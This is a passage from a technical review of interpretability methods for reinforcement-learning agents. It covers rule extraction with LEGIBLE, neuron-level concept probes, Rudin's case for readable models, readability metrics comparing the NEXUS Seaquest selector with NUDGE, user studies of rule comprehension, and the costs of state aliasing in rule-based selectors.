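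Next, LEGIBLE looks for rules that each describe when the network takes or avoids a single action. It keeps only rules that are right at least 90% of the time and apply in at least 1% of cases. It doesn't try to explain the remaining decisions, so it produces a partial description of the network rather than a full surrogate.

LEGIBLE tests the network by extending each rule to similar situations. If the network avoids going north when there is a wall to the north, it should also avoid going east when there is a wall to the east. LEGIBLE rotates each Pac-Man rule through all four directions, forces the agent to obey the resulting set, and compares its reward with what it gets when playing freely. If obeying the rules brings significantly more reward, the network had learned to act well in one situation but not in the related ones.

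One such rule was not to go north if there is no food there and a wall is in the way. Enforcing it in all four directions improved the score. The network had learned something narrower than avoiding walls, and some of its rules for the other directions applied only under several extra conditions. A person who read only the rule for north would have concluded that the network had learned to avoid walls in general.

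Between 5% and 16% of the rule sets in each environment revealed a weakness of this kind. In Pac-Man this was clearly better than random rules of similar length, which revealed one at most 4% of the time. But in three of the driving simulations, random rules revealed more weaknesses than the extended ones. A few of the findings are also probably due to chance, since Tappler and colleagues tested dozens of rule sets at the usual 5% significance threshold.

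They then enforced the most useful rule sets together. The table shows the average reward in three of the environments, including the one with the largest relative gain and one with among the smallest.

| Environment | Network alone | With enforced rules | Network trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, original level | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
| Fast highway | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
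| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

Most of the other environments also showed clear gains. The rules that helped therefore described well what the network should have done in those situations, but not what it did.

### Looking inside the network

All of these methods measure how the network's outputs depend on its inputs, without using its internal workings. Another approach is to examine its activations, the numbers its internal units compute while it runs.

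*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for units that correspond to concepts people can understand. The researchers define simple concepts as yes-or-no functions of the state, like the predicates in a rule-based selector. They apply each concept to a sequence of states and compare the answers with each unit's activity in the same states. In Seaquest, for example, one unit might be active in almost exactly the states where oxygen is below 10.

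Such a match shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose an action. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the unit's activation while the network is running and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this further step with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network has no built-in planner, but it behaves as if it plans. The researchers looked for concepts useful for planning with probes, small models used to detect a concept in a network's activations. They then intervened on the agent in levels with a shortcut for the player or a box, and in other levels where they aimed to make it play optimally. They also checked whether the concepts appeared during training when the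 planning-like behaviour did, and applied the method to other network designs and a small version of Pac-Man.

An intervention of this kind is better evidence of what determines a network's choice than a surrogate is, because it acts on the computation that produces the choice. A successful intervention shows that a concept influences the behaviour, but there may be other influences that nobody has looked for. A rule trace is more complete because it lists everything that can affect the choice of sub-policy.

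*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) applies concept-based distillation, which combines named concepts with a surrogate, to reinforcement learning. An explanation in terms of "enemy close" is easier to understand than one in terms of coordinates, but the concepts belong to the distilled model, and the original network may not contain anything equivalent. This doubt doesn't arise if an agent has to make its decisions through such concepts from the start. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes such agents, called SCoBots, and reports that inspecting their decisions helped identify previously unknown cases in which an agent pursued the wrong goal.

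### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin argues that people in high-stakes areas, such as medicine and criminal justice, should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main point is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a person who can't tell which explanations are wrong has little reason to trust any of them. When something goes wrong, that person also has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

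She also rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. For data with meaningful features, she finds that the difference is often negligible. COMPAS can use more than 130 factors. A learned rule list predicts new arrests about as well on data from one Florida county, using only age, sex and the number of past offences:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
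2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This has the same form as the Seaquest program. Choosing a sub-policy also resembles the problems Rudin has in mind, since it depends on a few meaningful facts such as the oxygen level and the number of divers aboard. Her argument is therefore a good reason to prefer a rule-based selector to a neural one with a surrogate, if the rules perform about as well.

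A rule-based design is less helpful when the network already exists. If an agent has just caused an accident, an investigator needs to know why *that* agent acted as it did, and building a more readable one won't answer the question. By contrast, LIME only needs to query the network, and LEGIBLE worked on standard agents not designed to be readable.

Rudin's alternative is also harder to apply to aiming, steering and dodging. Emunds and colleagues left these to neural networks because rules for single actions quickly become too numerous to read. The rule trace therefore doesn't show why the submarine moved left. A post-hoc method can offer an explanation, though it may be only approximate.

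Post-hoc methods can also reveal factors that nobody thought to include in a rule. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. No doctor would have written a rule about that word. She writes that either a readable model or a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem, and so concedes that an imperfect explanation can still help find faults.

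She argues that a readable model might find any hidden patterns that an opaque model finds, if researchers make it flexible enough. This is plausible for a model that learns its rules from data, as the Florida list did. It doesn't apply to the rule-based NEXUS selector, because training can't add a predicate to it. But if the designers trained a neural selector on the same game and studied how its choices change with depth, for example, they might find that they need a predicate for depth.

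### When the surrogate replaces the network

The objection about fidelity applies only while the network makes the decisions. If a designer discards the network and lets the surrogate choose, the surrogate becomes the policy, and its rules are the real reasons for its choices. It may still disagree with the old network in 50 out of 1,000 states, but those are now differences between two policies, and the designer only needs to check whether the new one performs well.

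VIPER's trees can replace the network they came from, and so can the refined Mario rules, which played about as well as their network. The first ten Mario rules couldn't, though they were easier to read. A designer who wants to replace a network should therefore test the surrogate in the game itself, because high fidelity doesn't guarantee a good score.

LEGIBLE replaces the network only in some states. If exactly one rule for taking an action applies, the agent follows it, and the rule is the real reason for the action. Otherwise, the program sets the values of any forbidden actions to minus infinity, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest network value. The hybrid NEXUS selector limits the choice of sub-policy in the same way. In both systems, the rules fully explain why an option was unavailable, but not why the network rated one remaining option above another.

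A designer could also use distillation to build a selector. The designer would take a neural selector that has learned from experience, fit a small tree to its choices, check that the tree plays well, and then let the tree choose among the sub-policies. Each choice would have an exact trace, and the thresholds would come from training instead of a person's guess. None of the three NEXUS selectors works this way.

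### Using both in one agent

A rule-based selector makes post-hoc study of its sub-policies easier because the trace shows which network to study. For example, if a submarine moves left while surfacing and a researcher suspects that it is avoiding a shark, the researcher can test that explanation on the network that was active.

One test is to move the shark from the right of the submarine to the left. If the submarine then moves right, the suspicion was probably correct. This is a version of the mirror test that Atrey and colleagues used in Breakout. It suits NEXUS well because the agent's input is a table of objects, so the researcher only has to change the shark's position in the table. The edited state could occur in a real game, unlike a screen with a blurred patch.

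A researcher who moves the shark to test one network has to make sure that the move doesn't also change which network the selector picks. While oxygen is below 10, the surfacing rule holds wherever the shark is, so moving the shark affects only the surfacing network. But if the shark comes within 40 pixels while the rescuing network is in control, the close-enemy rule takes over and the submarine starts to fight. A researcher who looked only at the screen might wrongly conclude that the rescuing network responds to sharks, but the trace would show that the selector had switched networks. To study the rescuing network on its own, the researcher can keep the shark at least 40 pixels away or turn off the selector for the test.

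The designers could use LEGIBLE's method to extend this from one decision to many. They could mine rules from the surfacing network's games, such as "move left if there is a shark above and to the right", mirror them, and check whether enforcing the mirrored rules reduces collisions. If it does, the network has learned to avoid sharks on one side better than on the other. The designers could then train it on more sharks from the weaker side, or enforce the mirrored rule. Enforcing the rule would also give some of the submarine's individual movements an exact trace.

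## How is readability measured, and do people understand such rules?

A rule trace can be exact and still be hard to follow. If the Seaquest selector had 400 mutually exclusive rules, every choice would still trace back to exactly one of them, but few people could predict the next choice by reading the list. Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will choose. The obvious way to measure it is to give people the policy and test them. Emunds and colleagues instead took the easier route of counting the parts of their rules and comparing the totals with those of NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose single actions.

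### Counting rules and checks

Their comparison uses the number of rules, the number of conditions in all the rules together, and the average decision path length. A path is one way through the program to an answer, and its length is the number of conditions a reader has to check along the way. The average gives every path the same weight:

average decision path length = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ) / k

where k is the number of paths and each C is the number of checks on one of them. The results for Seaquest are:

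| Policy | Rules | Conditions | Checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rule-based selector | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| NEXUS, hybrid selector | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |

The rule-based selector has four paths, one for each rule. Reaching the surfacing rule takes one check, because low oxygen is enough to settle the choice. The close-enemy rule takes three, since the reader first has to find that oxygen isn't low and that the divers aren't all aboard. The diver rule and the default rule take four each:

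(1 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 3.00

For NUDGE, Emunds and colleagues add up the conditions of every rule from the top of the list down to the one that holds. The first two rules send the submarine up for air or to deliver divers and have one condition each. The third, for firing left, has four. The first three paths therefore cost 1, 2 and 6 checks, and the last costs all 46. Together the 16 paths cost 377:

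377 / 16 = 23.56

By this count, NUDGE takes almost eight times as many checks as the selector.

### Recounting the checks

Part of that gap comes from counting the two systems differently. When a rule joins its conditions with "and", a reader can abandon it at the first false one. The count for the selector allows a reader to stop early at the surfacing rule, but the count for NUDGE includes every condition of every failed rule. Suppose instead that each failed rule in NUDGE costs a single check. Reaching the first rule then involves no failed rules, reaching the second involves one, and so on up to 15:

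(0 + 1 + … + 15 + 46) / 16 = (120 + 46) / 16 ≈ 10.4

This figure is a lower bound, because it assumes that the first condition of every failed rule is false, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose a submarine is facing left, with one enemy to its right at the same depth. The sixth rule applies and turns the submarine to the right. But both firing rules first test whether an enemy is at the same depth, which is true here, so the reader must check four conditions of the first firing rule and three of the second to find a false one. The whole path takes 14 checks, compared with 18 in the published count and 9 in the most favourable one.

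When both systems are treated alike, NUDGE still needs at least three times as many checks: 23.56 against 3.25 if the reader never stops early, and about 10.4 against 3.00 if the reader stops as early as possible.

Both counts for NUDGE also count conditions again when the reader has already checked them. Its 46 conditions contain only 20 different tests, and one of these, "an enemy is visible", appears in eight rules. With one enemy, one missile and one diver, a reader who writes down each answer would need at most 20 checks. That is fewer than the published average but more than the selector's maximum of four.

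A bigger problem is that NUDGE applies all its rules at once rather than from top to bottom. In *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* by Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), which introduced the system, each rule has a learned weight. NUDGE combines these weights with the probabilities of facts about the game to score each action, then converts the scores into action probabilities with a softmax.

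The Seaquest rules make little sense as an ordered list. The rules for dodging a missile upwards and downwards have identical conditions, so the second would never apply. The submarine could dodge an enemy only when both are at exactly the same horizontal position. Dodging requires a visible enemy at the same depth, and at any other horizontal position one of the four earlier rules for firing or turning already applies.

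To predict NUDGE's choice properly, a person would need all the conditions and the weights. When Delfosse and colleagues set all the weights to 1 in Loot, a game about matching keys to chests, the average return fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about what a random agent gets. So the published count probably makes NUDGE's list of rules look harder to read than it is, but makes the weighted system that plays the game look easier to read than it is.

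### How often each path occurs

The agent uses some paths more often than others, so weighting each path's length by its share of the time steps gives a better average than weighting all paths equally. The table below does this for two invented styles of play. The fighting style spends 80% of steps on enemies, 10% on divers and 10% on surfacing, while the rescuing style spends 40%, 50% and 10%. The calculation uses the published path lengths, assumes that the selector's default rule accounts for 20% of steps, and spreads NUDGE's steps evenly within each group of rules, ignoring the dodging rules.

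| | Mostly fighting | Mostly rescuing |
|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16.3 | 26.9 |
| Rule-based selector | 3.1 | 3.5 |

For the selector in the fighting style, this is 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.1. NUDGE's figure changes much more, because its rules for divers come last and take 37 to 46 checks each. A rule's position in a list therefore matters as much as its length, and a designer can make a list quicker to use by putting common cases early. In Seaquest that would conflict with safety, since surfacing is rare but has to come first.

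The hybrid selector's figure of 2.50 also depends on how often its rules need a third test. They always test whether a diver is available and whether oxygen is low, and they test whether all the divers are aboard only if oxygen isn't low. Emunds and colleagues assume that the third test is needed half the time. But the hybrid agent was allowed to surface in only about a tenth of steps, so oxygen was low in at most a tenth, and the third test was needed in at least nine tenths. That gives an average of at least 2.9 tests.

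### What the counts leave out

NUDGE's rules choose the action, while the selector's rules choose only a sub-policy. A person working out by hand whether a fighting submarine will fire, turn or dive would also have to compute the fighting network's output, which takes more than 8,000 multiplications. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that their figures cover only the rules.

Measuring only the rules can be misleading. The hybrid selector scores better than the rule-based selector on all three measures, even though a neural network makes its final choice whenever the rules allow more than one sub-policy. A purely neural selector has no rules, so it would score zero, the best possible result. The counts are useful for comparing two policies only if rules handle the same share of the decision-making in both.

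They also don't include the work inside a predicate. "Oxygen is low" is one comparison, but "an enemy is close" means finding the distance to each enemy and comparing it with 40 pixels. With five enemies on the screen, that one condition takes five distance calculations and five comparisons. NUDGE's conditions have the same problem, so leaving this work out doesn't obviously favour either system.

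A designer can easily manipulate these measures by combining several conditions into one predicate. For example, if a single predicate called "must surface" replaced "oxygen low or all divers aboard", the paths would take 1, 2, 3 and 3 checks, and the average would fall from 3.00 to 2.25. The agent would behave as before, but a reader would have to look up the definition of "must surface" to learn why it surfaced.

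### Why a tree may be unreadable

Decision trees have a reputation for being easy to read, but a neural network can also be written as one. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) converts small networks into equivalent trees to extract reusable sub-policies. Although the conversion isn't meant to make the networks readable, it is a good test of whether the tree form alone makes a policy easy to read.

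It works for networks built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore a yes-or-no test of whether its sum is positive, and once a reader knows all the results, the network reduces to one weighted sum of its inputs.

The example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. The tree first tests whether 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 is above zero, then applies the corresponding test for the second unit. If both tests fail, the network gives one of its two actions a probability of σ(1), or about 73%, whatever the exact inputs, where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. If only the first test passes, the probability is σ(−2x₁ − x₂). The tree has seven nodes, with one for the first test, two for the second and four for the outcomes.

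Each extra unit adds another level to the tree, so a network with one hidden layer of *d* units becomes a tree with 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes. Ten units give 2,047 nodes, and 64 units, the width of the layers in NEXUS, give about 37 billion billion. The tree makes the same choices as the network, and every choice has an exact trace, but that trace consists of the results of 64 tests on weighted sums of positions and speeds. The Seaquest program is readable because it is short and tests things a player would recognize.

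### Measuring readability by computer

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried to compare trees, networks and other policies on the same scale. They measured how long a computer takes to choose an action, to estimate the effort of following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes, to estimate the effort of reading all of it. Following one path through a large tree may be quick even though reading the whole tree is not, so the two measures can differ.

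Before measurement, each policy was rewritten as a plain Python program with every operation spelled out. A network normally uses matrix operations that hide most of the arithmetic, and without the rewriting, policies of the same type got almost the same score regardless of size.

The researchers fitted about 40,000 policies to the choices of trained networks, mostly on simple control tasks. Trees scored as more readable than networks when readability was measured by time, but networks sometimes scored better when it was measured by size. No type of policy had the best compromise between readability and reward on every task. A small network was best for landing a spacecraft in LunarLander, and a tree was best for the Atari game Pong. In Seaquest, none of the fitted policies reached the researchers' threshold for solving the game. These policies weren't hierarchical, so the result isn't evidence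 against a readable selector with neural sub-policies.

Kohler and colleagues note that their results agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. But how hard a model is for a computer to run is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a person to follow. A processor can multiply a speed by −30.830 about as easily as it can compare oxygen with 10, while most people find the multiplication harder. Measuring size in bytes can also penalize clear names, since "oxygen_low" takes up more space than "a5".

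### What people can do with rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity make rules harder for people to use. They recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mainly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. Participants read rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, a subject chosen so that nobody would have prior knowledge of it. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was right.

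The table shows how much each kind of complexity added to the time for a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. These concepts had by far the largest effect, which was clear in both versions. Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either. The report is inconsistent about length. According to the text, its effect was significant only for meals, but the results table shows smaller p-values for medicines.

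The participants were also slower when the rules defined a concept once and then referred to it by name. Writing out the conditions each time saved about 8 seconds for meals and 13 for medicines, even though it made the lines longer. This counts against the "must surface" predicate, which would shorten the path but give the reader another definition to look up. The effect may be smaller in Seaquest, because "oxygen low" already means something to most people, while the aliens' concepts were new.

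None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so the difficulty probably showed up as extra time. Their longest rule sets had ten lines, which suggests that people who can follow such rules at all would manage the four in Seaquest. Emunds and colleagues use as their benchmark the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. The results with ten lines cast some doubt on that benchmark, because readers with the rules on the screen don't have to remember them all.

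Questions about a changed fact were the hardest. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to make predictions, and got them wrong more often. An observer is likely to ask such a question after an accident, such as "Would the submarine still have surfaced with oxygen at 12?" A tool that displays the trace could answer it by running the rules again with the new value.

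The form of the rules may also matter. Lage and colleagues report that, in a user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from a rule set than from a rule list. The NEXUS selector is a rule list, though a very short one. Lage and colleagues also cite a credit-scoring study by Huysmans and colleagues, in which people were more accurate with decision tables than with other types of model.

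### Predicting an agent's behaviour

Most of these studies involve single decisions. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) instead tested whether people could predict an agent that acts continuously, a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The 231 participants watched a video of the car and predicted its next moves in four short scenes. They then repeated the predictions with an explanation of the car's policy.

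The policy was a complete decision tree of depth three. Each participant saw it as a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a program of if-else statements. All four formats contained the same logic and required three tests per decision, which is also the average for the NEXUS selector. If only path length mattered, the format would have made no difference.

It made a large one. People who saw the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than those who saw the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those who saw the paragraph. The researchers also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

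score = Σ (confidence × result) after the explanation − Σ (confidence × result) before it

The result is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 on that question. Compared with the simplified text, the tree raised the total by 2.5 and the program raised it by 1.4.

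By contrast, participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and the program as the hardest to use. One participant called the program "functionally useless". People with less programming experience did relatively better with the simplified text.

NEXUS presents its four rules as a program, but a tree diagram might suit most observers better. Asking them which they prefer isn't a good way to decide. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, participants preferred decision trees to explanations based on probabilities or on what would have happened otherwise, and the designers added colour to highlight the path behind each recommendation. But they caution that this preference doesn't show that trees improve understanding or clinical performance.

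People may also want to know what an action will lead to, which a rule trace doesn't show. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examined 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Most mentioned a future action that the current one would make possible, such as training soldiers to attack later. The researchers then built a system that gives explanations of this kind, which did better than two other types of explanation in a test with 90 people. A NEXUS trace shows that the submarine is fighting because an enemy is close, but not that it will head for the diver afterwards. An observer can work that out from the next rule in the list, provided that the diver is still there.

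### Would readers notice a bad rule?

People who can predict a policy may still be unable to tell when it is wrong. An observer may correctly predict that the submarine will surface at an oxygen reading of 8 without noticing that 8 is too low for it to reach the surface safely. A clear explanation might discourage people from looking for such problems. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues of clinical decision support, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust somewhat.

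This risk seems especially relevant to NEXUS, because its readable rules only choose which network steers. Someone who has checked all four rules may feel they understand the submarine, but the surfacing network could still steer it into a shark.

Emunds and colleagues leave a user study of their agents to future work. Participants would probably score high if asked to predict the sub-policy in ordinary states, because the rules are so short. A study would be more informative if it asked for the submarine's next action, included states near a threshold, such as those with an enemy at 39 or 41 pixels, and planted a mistake in some participants' rules, such as an oxygen threshold of 2, to see who finds it. A comparison group could see the neural selector's action values for the same states. The difference between the groups would show how much the rules help, which the number of conditions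 in the rules does not measure.

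## What can mutually exclusive rules not express?

A rule-based selector can respond only to differences that its predicates measure. The Seaquest program has four predicates and assigns one of three sub-policies to each of their 16 combinations of values, which allows 3¹⁶ = 43,046,721 different selectors. None of them can choose fighting in one state and rescuing a diver in another if all four predicates have the same values in both.

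This limit comes from the four predicates, not from mutual exclusivity. A designer can write any of the 43 million selectors as mutually exclusive rules, if necessary with a separate rule for each combination of predicate values. Overlapping rules ranked by priority express the same 43 million, because they also select one sub-policy for each combination. To express more, a selector needs more information than the four predicates supply.

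### States that look alike

Aliasing occurs when states that call for different choices have the same predicate values. For example:

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 50 | 50 |
| Divers aboard | 2 | 2 |
| Nearest enemy | 10 pixels away, approaching | 38 pixels away, leaving |
| Nearest diver | 70 pixels away | 5 pixels away |
| Sensible choice | fight | rescue |

In both states, oxygen isn't low, the submarine has room, an enemy is within 40 pixels and a diver is available, so the close-enemy rule applies and the submarine fights. In the second state, it would do better to pick up the diver first. Moving the diver rule above the close-enemy rule would fix that, but the submarine would then go after a distant diver even with an enemy 10 pixels away.

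Aliasing affects only the choice of sub-policy. The fighting network still receives the full table of objects, so it can treat the two enemies differently once it is in control.

Treating several states as one, which researchers call state abstraction, does no harm if the same choice is best in all of them. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, mention earlier criteria for grouping states that preserve the best policy or lose little, and point out that all of them require knowing how actions change the state. A designer who lacks that knowledge has to find out by experiment whether four predicates are enough.

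The 2025 NEXUS poster by Emunds and colleagues may contain a real case. At the first of its three moments, the hybrid agent's network gives fighting a higher value than rescuing, 156.10 to 151.42. At the second, rescuing has the higher value, 277.47 to 273.32, so the agent rescues. The rules apparently excluded surfacing both times, so oxygen wasn't low and the divers weren't all aboard. They permitted rescuing both times, so a diver was available. Three of the four predicates therefore have the same values at both moments.

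The fourth is whether an enemy was close. In the later paper, Emunds and colleagues confirm that one was close at the first moment, but they say only that the diver was "more accessible" at the second. If an enemy was also within 40 pixels at the second moment, the two states are aliased and the rule-based selector would fight in both. If not, the diver rule would hold at that moment, and the selector would make the same choice as the network both times. The margins are also small, at 3.0% and 1.5% of the larger value, so it isn't certain that switching to rescue was better.

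### How much a wrong choice can cost

A short derivation limits the damage. Suppose the sub-policies are fixed, and compare the rule-based selector with an ideal one that uses the full state. Let V\*(s) be the expected discounted reward from state *s* if the ideal selector makes every choice. Let Q\*(s, m(s)) be the reward if the rule-based selector *m* chooses the sub-policy for one step and the ideal selector makes every later choice. The difference is the cost of that one choice:

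gap(s) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, m(s))

Now let V(s) be the reward if the rule-based selector makes all the choices, and let loss(s) = V\*(s) − V(s). In both Q\*(s, m(s)) and V(s), the same sub-policy acts first, so the first reward and the chances of each next state s′ are the same. The two differ only in what happens from s′ onwards, which gives

loss(s) = gap(s) + γ × (expected loss at s′)

If no gap is larger than *e*, the largest loss L satisfies L ≤ e + γL, and therefore

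L ≤ e / (1 − γ)

With the discount factor of 0.99 from the Atari experiments and *e* = 1, a selector can lose up to 100 points of discounted reward, because it may lose up to one point at every step.

Usually it won't. Applying the loss equation repeatedly shows that the total loss is the discounted sum of the gaps the agent actually meets:

loss(s₀) = expected value of gap(s₀) + γ gap(s₁) + γ² gap(s₂) + …

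The bound applies the largest gap to every step. If a gap of 1 occurs once every 20 steps and the other choices are right, the loss is about 5. Rare but serious mistakes make the bound even looser. If one bad choice per game loses 50 points, *e* is 50 and the bound is 5,000, although the loss can't exceed 50.

The poster's numbers show how uninformative the bound can be. Suppose the second moment is a case of aliasing, the network's estimates are accurate, and the rule-based selector chooses to fight. Then *e* is at least 4.15 and the bound is at least 415, which is more than the state's estimated value. A researcher would need to measure how often such states occur to learn whether aliasing matters in Seaquest.

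The bound also assumes fixed sub-policies, but NEXUS trains them together with the selector, so a different selector would result in different sub-policies.

### When memory or chance helps

A selector that could use the full state would need neither memory nor randomness, because every finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that always makes the same choice in the same state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), show that this no longer holds when an agent can't tell certain states apart. Their examples group states under shared labels, much as the Seaquest predicates do.

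One example has two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. With a reward of 1 for the right action, it works like this:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| First state | +1, move to the second state | −1, stay |
| Second state | −1, stay | +1, move to the first state |

An agent that can tell the states apart earns 1 at every step. One that can't, and always makes the same choice, gets stuck. If it always takes A, it earns 1 in the first state, moves to the second and loses 1 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are:

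| Policy | Discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Knows which state it is in | 100 |
| Alternates A and B, starting with the wrong one | 98 |
| Chooses A or B at random | 0 |
| Always takes the same action | −98 at best |

Choosing at random wins half the time. Alternating between actions does almost as well as knowing the state, but the agent has to remember its last action. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant scales the differences between these policies, so confusing just two states can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward.

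The example also shows when the bound is exact. Taking A once in the second state loses 2, so the bound is 2 / 0.01 = 200. An agent that starts there and always takes A gets −100 instead of 100. It loses the full 200 because each mistake returns it to the same state, where it repeats the mistake.

Something similar could happen to the submarine near a threshold. Suppose a diver floats beside a slow enemy. The rescuing network steers towards the diver until the enemy is within 40 pixels, when the close-enemy rule takes over. If the fighting network then backs away to line up a shot, the distance rises above 40 pixels again and the diver rule returns. The submarine could hover there without finishing either task, because each sub-policy undoes the other's progress. Rapid switching would then harm the agent's performance as well as make the log untidy.

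A designer can break the loop with two thresholds. The submarine starts fighting when an enemy comes within 40 pixels and continues until the enemy is more than 50 away:

- If an enemy is within 40 pixels, or the submarine was already fighting and an enemy is within 50, fight.

The same device would let the submarine start surfacing at an oxygen reading of 10 and continue until the reading reaches 60, instead of leaving the surface as soon as the reading returns to 10.

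The only memory these rules need is which sub-policy ran at the previous step. If the log includes this as another predicate, the rules can stay mutually exclusive, and exactly one rule still applies to each choice. But the explanation for a choice may depend on earlier steps. A submarine might fight an enemy 45 pixels away only because the enemy was 38 pixels away a moment earlier, and an observer would have to find that earlier entry in the log.

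A simpler kind of memory holds each choice for a minimum number of steps. This also prevents rapid switching, but it could make the submarine keep fighting for several steps after its oxygen falls below 10.

Random choices are harder to explain with a trace. The trace can record that a rule gave fighting a probability of 60% and rescuing 40%, and which one was drawn, but there is no reason for the outcome of the draw. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, consider random policies partly because methods that use memory to work out a hidden state are "notoriously expensive". That argument is weak for Seaquest, because the agent already has the full table of objects and a designer can easily give the selector a missing fact or one step of memory.

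Aliasing also makes good rules harder to learn. A designer might use Q-learning, instead of choosing by hand, to decide what the agent does in each of the 16 combinations. But the value of fighting when "an enemy is close and a diver is available" is an average over many different states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one. Singh and colleagues show that the values Q-learning converges to therefore depend on how the agent behaved during training, and they conjecture that Q-learning won't generally find the best fixed choices. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, but that such policies often do fairly well and some other learning methods often find good ones.

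### Adding predicates

The obvious repair is to measure what the selector is missing. In the example with the two divers, a fifth predicate, "the nearest diver is nearer than the nearest enemy", separates the states. The new list would be:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, surface.
2. If a diver is available and nearer than the nearest enemy, rescue.
3. If an enemy is close, fight.
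4. If a diver is available, rescue.
5. Otherwise, fight.

The submarine now fights in the first state and rescues in the second. The fifth predicate doubles the combinations to 32 and raises the number of possible selectors to about 1.85 quadrillion, but the list grows by only one line. The number of combinations limits the length a list might need but doesn't determine its usual length.

Choosing the right predicate matters more than having many. Suppose the submarine should always deal with whichever is nearer, the enemy or the diver, and both are up to 80 pixels away. With only fixed distances, a designer could write rules that fight if the enemy is within 20 pixels, otherwise rescue if the diver is within 20, otherwise fight if the enemy is within 40, and so on in steps of 20. That takes seven rules, counting a default that fights, and is still wrong for an eighth of all pairs of distances.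 Steps of 10 take 15 rules and are wrong for a sixteenth. A single predicate that compares the two distances is right in every case.

But a designer has to know which comparison matters, and the nearer object may be the wrong one to respond to. If a diver is 8 pixels away and a shark 10, the new list sends the submarine to the diver. Preventing that requires another condition, and the next failure might involve the enemy's direction or a second shark. Emunds and colleagues expect that rules for every such situation would make the policy longer and harder to interpret.

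Akrour and colleagues replace hard thresholds with gradual ones. Their policies for simulated robots consist of lines of the form "if the state is close to this example, do this action", with the examples taken from states that the robot actually reached. Every line has some influence at all times, which shrinks with distance:

wᵢ = cᵢ exp(−τ × distanceᵢ²), and share of line i = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + 1)

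Here cᵢ is a learned weight and τ sets how quickly the influence fades. The extra 1 is for a default action, which has the most influence when the state is unlike all the examples. If two lines have *w* values of 0.9 and 0.6, their shares are 36% and 24%, and the default has 40%. The robot's average action is the average of the three actions, weighted by these shares.

The robot's action changes smoothly as it moves from one example towards another, so there is no threshold for it to switch back and forth across. As few as ten examples were enough to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. An observer can also take a large default share as a warning that the state is unfamiliar. However, no single line determines an action, and averaging works only for quantities such as forces, since a game controller has no setting halfway between "up" and "fire".

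### Rules that narrow the choice

The rules of the hybrid NEXUS selector may overlap, because they determine only which sub-policies are admissible. In Seaquest, there are three:

- Fighting is always admissible.
- Rescuing is admissible if a diver is available.
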